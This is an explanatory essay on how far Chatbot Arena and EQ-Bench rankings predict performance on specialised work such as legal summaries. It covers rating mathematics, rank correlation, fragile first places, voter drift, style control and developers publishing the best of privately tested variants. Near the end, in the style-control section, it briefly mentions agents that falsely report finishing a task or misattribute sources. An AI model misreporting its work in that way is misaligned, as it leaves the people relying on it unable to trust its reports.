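# The validity of Chatbot Arena and EQ-Bench rankings for specialised tasks

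## What a leaderboard rank is taken to show

Chatbot Arena and EQ-Bench are public leaderboards that rank AI models. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks them by the votes of anonymous visitors, who each ask a question and pick the answer they prefer from two. EQ-Bench uses an AI model to score other models on emotional intelligence and creative writing. AI developers routinely cite Arena ranks when they announce a new model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* describes companies that use ranking sites to narrow hundreds of models down to a few when choosing one to buy.

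A law firm might want a model to summarise witness statements and write first drafts of letters to clients. If nobody there has time to try thirty models, a partner might buy access to whichever one ranks first in Arena's overall table. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, that would have been Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, rated 1527, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

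The partner reasons that because visitors preferred this model's answers in the comparisons that Arena ran, it is a better model in general, and that it will therefore write better summaries of witness statements. Either conclusion can be false even if the claim before it is true.

### How the tables score models

Here, "model" means a large language model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes language models as systems trained to predict the next word in a sequence; the large ones have billions of adjustable parameters. More precisely, a model predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes its answer by choosing one token after another. This choice usually involves some chance, so the same prompt (the text a user sends) can produce different answers.

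A leaderboard needs a judge and a method to rank models by their answers. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Arena's visitors are its judges, and a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts their votes into one rating per language model. A judge can also use a rubric, which is a fixed list of criteria on which an answer earns marks. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare other models' answers. EQ-Bench combined these methods on its May 2025 leaderboard, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 compared pairs of answers to difficult role-plays on eight criteria, including demonstrated empathy, social dexterity and depth of insight.

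Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. EQ-Bench followed in December 2023 with a paper by Samuel Paech.

### From votes to witness statements

Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with an estimated rating of 1527 plus or minus 10, based on 4,262 votes. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, ranked second at 1520 plus or minus 5. The seven-point gap between them is within the margin of error, and IT之家 advises readers to treat such gaps as ties.

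First place can also depend on very few votes. MIT News reports that Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen, Dennis Wei and Tamara Broderick looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. On one ranking with more than 57,000 votes, they needed to remove only two. On another platform, with expert annotators and higher-quality prompts, they needed to remove 83 out of 2,575. If removing two votes changes the leader, the top two models were probably almost level, and a buyer loses little by picking either. But the table lists them as 1 and 2, and readers take the first to be better.

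Inferring that a model is better in general because visitors preferred it is a larger step. Arena's stated mission is to measure AI "for real-world use", and its home page invites people to vote for "the world's best AI models". When the project became a company, its founders promised that the leaderboard would "faithfully reflect our community's preferences by design". That promise is the narrowest of these claims and the easiest to defend. Visitors to a free website may prefer an answer for its quality, but they may also prefer it for its length, friendliness or neat formatting.

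In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue that people who evaluate AI tend to go straight from a vague concept to a measuring instrument, without first writing down what the concept includes. On Arena, nobody has to define "better", so each visitor applies their own definition and the rating averages over them. EQ-Bench does write its concept down, though only as eight headings, and readers still have to trust that Claude, the judge, gives its highest marks for depth of insight to the answers that have the most of it.

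In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) draw the harsher conclusion that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical questions, rather than performance in long tasks with real consequences. That may well be right, but their evidence doesn't establish what voters reward. They cite findings that some developers tested many private variants on Arena and published only the best, and that models came to fit Arena's particular conditions. These findings are a good reason to distrust the order of the rankings.

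Even if Gemini 4 Carbon is the better model overall, it may not be better at witness statements, which is what the firm needs. For example, Arena runs a separate ranking for front-end development, which means building the visible part of a website. In the same November week, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on that board but seventh overall, while Gemini 4 Carbon ranked fourth for front-end development. A web agency that followed the partner's method would have passed over the model that Arena's voters liked most for front-end work.

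Test conditions also differ from those in a working office. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) uses the term "situational external validity" for whether a test shows how a system will perform in the real world or only under laboratory conditions. The firm will give its model long confidential documents and its own standing instructions. Visitors to a public website are unlikely to paste in eighty pages of testimony, and any who did would need to know the case to notice if a summary left out an alibi.

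### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is taken to measure. The number of words in an answer is a very reliable score, because a second count gives the same number. But it is not a valid measure of legal skill, however carefully the words are counted.

Psychologists developed the vocabulary for this because they have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of intelligence. A model that does well on a benchmark (a standard test for models) with high construct validity for intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but if the benchmark has low construct validity, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.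 Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome that matters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) counts it as one part of the evidence for construct validity, and defines its predictive form narrowly, as whether the score forecasts performance in real deployment. For the law firm, the outcome might be the marks that senior lawyers give to summaries without knowing which model wrote them.

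A score can have some criterion validity even if its name misdescribes what it measures, as the first EQ-Bench shows. Paech gave models 60 questions in English that asked them to predict how strongly the characters in a dialogue would feel certain emotions. This version had no LLM judge, and its results were highly repeatable. Its scores also had a correlation of 0.97 with those on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects.

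Paech suggested that the two tests may capture similar aspects of broad intelligence. That reading is reasonable but awkward for a test of emotional intelligence, because a valid test, as Bean and colleagues explain, should correlate with tests of similar qualities and only with those. EQ-Bench's repeatability shows that it measured something stable, but the 0.97 correlation leaves open whether it measured emotional intelligence or general ability. The score could even help a buyer predict performance on legal work, for reasons unrelated to empathy.

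But the correlation doesn't refute the test either. Kearns analysed results from a large public collection of benchmarks and found that a model's size predicts its scores so strongly that attempts to extract separate abilities tend to recover size instead. If a sample runs from small models to very large ones, almost any two sensible tests will agree closely, even if they measure different things.

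Few people who build benchmarks check these matters thoroughly. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted fairly modest arguments, such as an author's suggestion that a design better captured what users want. About 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. Arena publishes margins of error, which puts it ahead of most of that field on reliability. These margins don't measure validity, because they describe only how far a rating might move if more visitors of the same kind cast more votes of the same kind.

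### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A researcher can test whether a leaderboard predicts expert marks by ranking the same models on each and comparing the two orders. The usual summary is a rank correlation, which ranges from -1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order).

Kendall's tau is the easier of the two common versions to understand, because it only involves counting. Take every possible pair of models. If both rankings put the same member of the pair ahead, the pair agrees; otherwise it disagrees. Then

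tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Suppose the law firm tests five models on its own files and gets nearly the same order as the leaderboard:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | A | B | C | D | E |
| Firm's own test | B | A | C | D | E |

Five models make ten pairs. Nine agree, and only the pair of A and B disagrees, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Spearman's rho starts from the places instead. It takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, adds up the squares of those differences, and for n models without ties computes

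rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here A and B each moved one place, so the squared differences in rank sum to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Squaring the differences makes rho more sensitive than tau to a model that moves many places. Rho also tends to be higher than tau on the same data, so a rho from one study isn't directly comparable with a tau from another.

Tau gives every pair of models the same weight, but a buyer cares mostly about the pairs that include the top model. Because A and B changed places, a firm that followed the leaderboard would have bought the wrong model, even though most people would call a tau of 0.8 strong agreement. If D and E had changed places instead, tau would still be 0.8 and the firm would have bought the right model.

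The problem gets worse with longer lists. If a leaderboard ranks thirty models, and the best one for the firm's work is seventh while the other 29 are in perfect order, only 6 of the 435 pairs are in the wrong order and tau is 0.97. Tau also doesn't measure selection regret, which is how much worse the chosen model performs than the best one.

The partner does have a reply to all this. If abilities mostly rise together, as the correlations of Paech and the analysis of Kearns both suggest, then a model near the top of any serious table ought to be decent at witness statements, and far better than one near the bottom. This is probably true. It is a good argument for using a leaderboard to throw out weak models, and a much poorer one for using it to choose among the strong. The November boards show the difference on a small scale. Seven models appear in both the overall and the front-end lists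 that IT之家 printed:

| Model | Overall rating | Front-end rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 1769 ± 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 1765 ± 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 1819 ± 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 1824 ± 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 1488 ± 4 | 1659 ± 6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1484 ± 4 | 1670 ± 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1482 ± 8 | 1683 ± 9 |

The two boards rate models on separate scales, so only their rank orders can be compared. The order matches for 13 of the 21 pairs of models and differs for 8, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.24. Twelve of the 13 matching pairs consist of one of the four Google and Anthropic models and one of the three Chinese models ranked below them. Within those two groups, the order matches for one pair out of nine.

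Seven models is a very small sample, and the lists cover only the top ten and the leading Chinese entries, which exaggerates the split into two groups. Several of the reversals could be noise, since the margins of error for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap on both boards and the overall ratings of the three Chinese models are nearly equal. The Claude models also ran on the two boards at different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. This difference may account for part of their rise. But the margins of error can't explain the reversal between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. Carbon leads by 24 points on one board and trails by 55 on the other, and the ranges don't overlap on either.

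## How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena's ratings start with visitors' votes. A visitor enters a prompt, such as a request for help with a letter disputing a parking fine, and the site shows two models' answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes this procedure as it worked in 2023 and 2024. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the official rankings still use only votes on anonymous models.

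Arena, not the visitor, picks the two models to compare, and it draws a new pair after every vote, even within the same chat. It also changes how often each model appears as it adds new models and retires old ones. Some models appear under codenames because developers use the site to test versions they haven't released.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes several filters that exclude votes from the ranking. Arena limits the number of votes it counts on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering (under 4%). Since September 2025, it has dropped votes from people who seem to vote arbitrarily.

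Arena had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, its word for comparisons between two models' answers, and in May 2026 it began to count the votes from them. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena found two biases in the votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects when it calculates ratings, so that they don't count towards a model's strength.

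### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model one number, its rating R, and turns the difference between two ratings into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is 1/2. If A leads by 30 points, 10^(−30/400) is 0.841, so the probability is 1/1.841, or about 54%. If A leads by 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is 0.562, so the probability is 1/1.562, or about 64%. If A leads by 400 points, the odds are ten to one in A's favour.

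The scores at the top of the table are much closer than the ranks suggest. On 22 November 2026, the top fifteen models on the Text Arena, the board for everyday chat, were within 34 points of each other (Arena, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led the second model by seven points, so it should win 51% of their battles, and 55% of its battles against the fifteenth.

Many votes have no winner. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena counts each win or loss twice, and each tie once as a win and once as a loss, so a tie is worth half a win to each side. In the log that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". At those rates, a model with a 30-point lead would win about 36% of its battles outright and lose about 28%, and the other 36% would have no winner.

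Chen and colleagues also count "both are bad" as half a win for each model when they calculate ratings, so a vote that rejects both answers has the same effect as one that finds both excellent. The rating therefore measures which of two models visitors prefer, not whether either is good enough to use. A law firm could buy the top-ranked model to summarise witness statements and find its summaries unusable.

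A program finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If there are only two models and A wins 64 of 100 battles, the best fit puts A 100 points ahead. With hundreds of models, the program adjusts all the ratings together until no change would make the votes more probable. People often call the result an Elo score, after the chess system, but chess ratings change after each game, while this method uses all the votes at once.

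Only the differences between ratings matter, so a rating of 1527 means nothing without the other ratings on the same board. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would change none of the probabilities, which is why Arena has to fix the scale. In the version that Huang and colleagues describe, it does this by giving Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, a rating of exactly 1114.

The formula also lets Arena compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points above C and should win 76% of their battles. Arena needs these indirect comparisons because the Text Arena's 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs, and in many of them one model was retired before the other was added.

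### One number for every kind of task

The rating method assumes that each model has a single strength that stays the same from one battle to the next. If A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, perhaps because C's style suits the prompts on which they meet, no three ratings can fit all three results, so the program calculates ratings that fit them approximately.

The same thing happens when strengths vary by task. Suppose A wins 60% of battles on everyday questions but only 30% on legal ones. If 5% of the prompts are legal, A wins 58.5% overall and leads by about 60 points. A lawyer who reads the table would choose A, although B is almost 150 points stronger on legal prompts. If half the prompts were legal, B would lead overall by about 35 points, with both models unchanged. So the overall rating depends on what visitors ask as well as on how well the models answer. Arena changed the mix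 of prompts when it started to count votes from converted chats, which have longer and harder prompts.

Arena doesn't treat any one model as best at everything. In February 2026 it released Max, a router that sends each prompt to whichever model Max rates most capable of handling it.

### The leaderboards in late 2026

Arena's remedy is to fit separate ratings to separate groups of votes. Its menu in November 2026 included boards for text, search, images, video, documents and web development. Within the Text Arena, it had introduced eight occupational categories a year earlier:

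- Software and IT services
- Writing, literature and language
- Life, physical and social science
- Entertainment, sports and media
- Business, management and financial operations
- Mathematics
- Legal and government
- Medicine and healthcare

An Expert board, introduced at the same time, uses only the 5.5% of prompts that Arena judges to be the most specific and to demand the most reasoning. An older category, Hard, includes about a third of all prompts.

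For the law firm, the legal board is probably an improvement on the overall table. But Arena sorts prompts by occupation, not the people who vote on them. A tenant who wants a deposit back and a solicitor who checks a limitation period may both end up in the legal category, and their votes count equally. Arena describes its voters as ranging from "AI enthusiasts and students to researchers, developers, and everyday users". A medical category built this way measures which answers visitors prefer when they ask about medicine, and they may be asking because they don't know the answer.

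The categories also differ greatly in size. Software and IT had 3,086,586 votes on 22 November, a third of the Text Arena's 9,241,799, according to Arena (2026). Even with that many votes, Gemini 4 Carbon led the category by only one point, which gives it a 50.1% chance of beating the second-placed model in a vote.

Several newer boards don't rely on votes alone. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on multi-step tasks, using signs such as whether people download the resulting files or have to try again. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) also lists a factuality ranking, added in July, which takes the accuracy of answers into account, and AutoEvals, which ranks models using reward models. Developers train reward models to predict human preferences, in this case from millions of Arena votes. AutoEvals is therefore a cheaper way to estimate voters' preferences, but it can't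 serve as an independent check on them.

Arena can also change what a board measures. In the autumn of 2026 it redefined two of Agent Arena's signals, which measure how well models respond to correction and how reliably they use the command line. After the second change, many models moved in the ranking even though the models were the same.

### What the margins of error cover

Ratings are less certain for new models and small categories because they have few votes. Arena used to estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which meant drawing many random samples from its votes, fitting ratings to each sample, and measuring how much the ratings varied. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives almost the same confidence intervals with far less computation. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its public ranking code, includes an example with 95% intervals.

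The intervals narrow slowly as votes accumulate. On one Arena board, a model with 3,309 votes has an interval of plus or minus 13 points, and a model with 64,350 votes has one of plus or minus 4. Ranks mean very little in categories with few votes. The leader of one category on LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 179 votes and a rating of 1503 plus or minus 47, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th.

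That range of places is what Arena calls the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. On the board with the 3,309-vote leader, the first three models had these ratings:

| Rank | Rating | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
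| 1 | 1550 ± 13 | 1537 to 1563 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 1547 ± 7 | 1540 to 1554 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 1533 ± 8 | 1525 to 1541 | 1 to 7 |

The third model trails the first by 17 points, but their intervals overlap, so it could still be the best of the three. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

Arena's intervals describe the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes. Huang and colleagues point out that such intervals assume the votes are independent draws from one population, which isn't quite true of Arena's votes. In the log that Chen and colleagues analysed, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on models that never changed. Votes in the same week also tended to move together. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this in an estimate of how voters' standards changed, their standard error rose from 0.07 to 0.18. Arena's intervals for ratings are probably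 somewhat too narrow as well, though not necessarily by the same factor.

Nor do the intervals show what visitors reward. Arena has a separate adjustment, called style control, for the effects of length and formatting.

### How few votes decide first place

The finding that removing two votes could change the leader comes from an old public sample of 57,477 Arena votes. Testing every pair of votes would have meant fitting the ratings more than 1.6 billion times, so Huang and colleagues used calculus to estimate how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They then removed the votes that contributed most, refitted the ratings, and checked whether the order had changed, so every reversal they report is real. Their search can miss smaller sets of votes, so their counts are upper limits on the number of votes that must be removed to change the order.

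The top two models in the sample were both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The second-ranked one had lost one battle to Vicuna 13B, ranked 43rd, and another to StripedHyena Nous 7B, ranked 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect on the ratings because the formula gives them a low probability. Removing those two losses moved the second model into first place. It had played more battles than any other model in the sample, so a shortage of votes can't explain the result.

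Removing the two most damaging votes is a severe test, since nobody would lose exactly those two by accident. Huang and colleagues also ran 100 trials in which they removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575 each time. The leader kept first place in 77 of them. This is a fairer test of ordinary luck, but a lead lost in 23 of 100 trials is still not very secure. When they treated models with overlapping intervals as tied, they had to remove 29 votes to change which models shared first place.

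Huang and colleagues compared Arena with MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions whose answers experts had compared. They had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%, to change MT-Bench's leader from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude v1. (MIT News reported 83 of 2,575.) Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert voters and better questions made MT-Bench more stable.

Expert voters plausibly make MT-Bench's ranking more robust than Arena's, but Huang and colleagues' own data make it doubtful that they explain most of the difference. When an LLM judge replaced the experts, changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 votes (1.67%), a far larger share than on Arena. MT-Bench also has only six models, of varied quality, while the Arena sample has 64, so MT-Bench is less likely to have two near-equals at the top. Huang and colleagues found that rankings tend to be fragile when ratings are close.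 The comparison therefore doesn't show how robust the ranking would be if experts voted on Arena's current leaders.

In May 2026, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi extended the test in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* by reversing existing votes and adding new ones, as well as removing votes. They used seven datasets, two of them from sport. The table shows how many changes were enough to replace the leader.

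| Data | Votes or games | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
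| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The two research teams' counts differ, by a factor of ten for WebDev Arena. Both are upper limits, so the smaller number is the better guide. NBA games clearly measure who wins at basketball, yet removing 17 of almost 110,000 games changes the top team. In any ranking of this kind, first place is fragile when the best two competitors are nearly equal, so a fragile first place isn't evidence that the votes are bad.

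The order as a whole is much harder to change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose 30 votes to reverse so as to disturb the entire Arena ranking as much as possible. Kendall's tau between the old and new orders fell only to about 0.985, which means that roughly 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed places. Reversing votes at random hardly changed tau. They also tried a stricter criterion, in which the lower model had to finish far enough ahead that the two models' intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average.

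Removing a whole model had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model in the Arena sample, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. They connect this with the retirement of old models. But Arena keeps retired models' battles in its calculations, so retiring a model stops new votes on it without deleting the old ones.

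These tests use samples from much smaller boards than today's, so they don't show how many votes it would take to move Gemini 4 Carbon out of first place. But a one-point lead in software, or a seven-point overall lead based on 4,262 votes, is the kind of gap that a few votes can close.

### Stricter voters

Users often complain that an AI model has got worse. Sometimes the developer has changed it, but users may also have come to expect more. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues separated these explanations by studying only models that stayed the same: dated versions that developers promise not to alter, and open models with fixed parameters. They tracked 1,260,967 votes on pairs of such models from May 2023 to August 2024.

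For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which has been taken as evidence that voters became stricter. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder prompts probably don't explain the trend. Chen and colleagues had no access to the text of the prompts, but when they adjusted for labels of language, difficulty and subject, the trend barely changed. It also appeared on easy prompts in English. A change in who was voting can't fully explain it either. The share rose by 1.90 points a month among returning voters, whom the researchers identified by network address, and people who arrived later were stricter from their first vote. This is good evidence that voters changed, but it doesn't show whether they demanded more or read more carefully.

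The models on Arena improved a great deal over the same period. A typical model from August 2024 should score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site went from 19.4% to 20.6%, because users' expectations rose about as fast as the models' quality.

The ranking was much less affected. When voters did choose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend over the year. It had fallen during 2023, when there were few votes and few models. The 2024 votes suggest that stricter voters don't put models in the wrong order.

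Votes without a winner may make the gaps between models look smaller. Suppose 64% of votes between two models have a winner, and the stronger model wins 66.7% of those. If the rest count as half a win for each model, the stronger model leads by about 75 points. If voters become stricter and only 50% of votes have a winner, the lead shrinks to about 59 points, even though neither model has changed and the stronger one still wins 66.7% of the votes that have a winner. Chen and colleagues found roughly this change in the share of votes with a winner over the first seven and a half months of 2024.

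A model's rating can change from one year to the next because voters have become stricter, visitors ask different questions, or Arena has changed its filters or added a new source of votes. When Arena began adding votes from converted chats, it warned that the scores of models active that spring might shift slightly. Comparing two models on the same board on the same day is therefore safer than comparing this year's table with a saved copy of last year's.

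The drift matters most for absolute judgements, such as the share of a model's answers that people reject. Chen and colleagues propose measuring it on models that never change and subtracting it from other models' results. They tried this on eighteen models, estimating the drift for each only from battles that did not include it. The correction reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Their data end in August 2024, so it is unknown whether voters have kept getting stricter at the same pace.

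## What Arena votes reward and how developers respond

Anyone can vote on Arena, so its ratings depend partly on who visits. In 2025 these visitors leaned towards software developers, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the site. In one public sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

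Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time, or roughly 2,000 English words, so no voter could have pasted in a long witness statement. Since March 2026 Arena has had a separate Document board for questions about uploaded PDFs, but the partner was reading the overall text table.

Visitors can vote after one exchange without reading either answer in full. This probably matters little for a joke or a recipe, but more for a 900-word answer about pension rules, where they could miss a mistake near the end.

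### Different voters, different rankings

Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, ran a similar contest called HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Participants picked their own topics, as on Arena, but had to send at least three messages before voting. The median session took about 15 minutes. Prolific recruited people from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census data. Arena can't make the same correction because its voters are anonymous.

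Petrova and colleagues measured how far each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average distance was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among Americans aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second with the younger group and tenth with the older one.

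Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise would also affect the political and ethnic groups, which were similar in size, so it can't easily explain why ranks moved about twice as far across age groups.

First place was more stable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall, and it ranked first with older users in both countries. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier account of the project, concluded that the differences between groups were too small to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking. This caution is notable because Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that recruited voters are better than volunteers.

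After short chats in HUMAINE, participants chose an overall winner 90% of the time, but when asked which model did better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of their answers were ties. Many of the conversations were about sport or cooking, so those issues may not have come up. Still, the results suggest that people will usually name a better model even when they can't say which is more trustworthy, and Arena asks only for the overall verdict.

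Petrova and colleagues cite two earlier studies of how people judge answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that people give too little weight to factual errors and that an assertive tone biases their ratings. Li and colleagues found that people favour answers that agree with their own stance and are less sensitive to mistakes. Neither study covered Arena's voters, but there is no obvious reason why they would differ.

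### Style control

In August 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Arena with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was much better. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, investigated the effect of response length and layout in *Does style matter?* and introduced style control.

The adjustment adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation. They measure the differences between two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each difference is relative to the two answers' total. If one answer has 520 tokens and the other 500, the length difference is 20/1020, or 0.02. If they have 40 and 20, it is 20/60, or 0.33. LMSYS then normalises these values so that the four effects can be compared. With the coefficients it estimated, the formula becomes

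ln(odds that A beats B) = (strength of A − strength of B) + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headings + 0.019 × bold

The program estimates the models' strengths and the coefficients for length and formatting together. The same two models meet many times, and the difference in length between their answers varies, which helps the program separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. The published rating uses only the strengths, so it estimates how often one model would beat another if their answers had the same length and formatting.

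Length had by far the largest effect. If two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is longer by one normalised unit (normally one standard deviation) has about a 56% chance of winning, or odds of about 1.28 to 1. A 43-point lead in the ratings would give the same odds.

The adjustment changed some ranks a great deal:

| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
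|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini, fell the most, and Claude 3 Opus rose the most. LMSYS wrote that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall table ranks the model sixth both before and after. These models are now obsolete, but the changes in rank show that a model could gain twelve places largely through long, tidy answers.

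Style control has since become the default on the text board, as LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* recorded in October 2026, so Gemini 4 Carbon's first place there is already adjusted for length and formatting. In August 2025, however, Arena went back to calculating its search board rankings without style control, because it had noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently.

### What the adjustment leaves in

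LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational. Nobody had shown voters long and short versions of the same answer, so the length coefficient may include the effect of anything that tends to accompany length. On reasoning questions, for example, a model that works through the steps writes a longer answer and is also more likely to be right, so style control may take away credit that the model deserves.

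When LMSYS left length out of its calculation, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers contain more lists, so the calculation attributed some of the effect of length to lists. The coefficient for length may likewise include some of the effect of thoroughness.

The formula also can't adjust for a quality that nobody has measured. A program can count headings, but it has no simple way to detect flattery or confident false statements. Arena has tried to extend the method to emotional tone, under the name sentiment control, after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive. Confident errors are harder to deal with because someone has to know the right answer. Arena now looks for them separately through its Alignment Index, released in October 2026, which covers agents that attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task.

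This doesn't rule out Landgrebe and Smith's view that preference leaderboards measure persuasiveness. But a correct answer is usually also the more persuasive one if the voter can check it. When the voter can't, the more persuasive answer may not be the correct one, and this probably happens more often in the legal and medical categories than in the overall table.

One can also object to removing style at all, because people have to read what a chatbot writes and clear headings make that easier. LMSYS accepted this and presented the adjustment as a way to see style and content separately, which I think is the right way to use it. The unadjusted ranking has some relevance if the law firm wants letters to clients, since layout and tone are part of that job. The firm should prefer the adjusted ranking if it wants summaries for a barrister, who will care mainly about whether they include the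 alibi.

### Private tests and the best of several scores

Developers know what the votes reward, and some have tested many versions of a model on Arena before release. Singh and colleagues studied about two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model at once, see the scores, and release only the version they liked best. They counted 27 such versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's leaderboard for images.

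Publishing the best of several scores inflates a rating even if the scores come from identical copies of a model. Suppose the model's true rating is 1200, and a test is equally likely to give 1190 or 1210, so that one test gives 1200 on average. If the developer tests two copies and keeps the higher score, it gets 1210 three times out of four, and the average rises to 1205. With ten copies, the chance that all of them score 1190 is 1 in 1,024, so the developer almost always gets 1210.

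Real scores vary more smoothly. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard error of 10 points (a 95% interval of about plus or minus 20), the expected inflation is:

| Copies tested | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the Canadian developer Cohere, to the real Arena site without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

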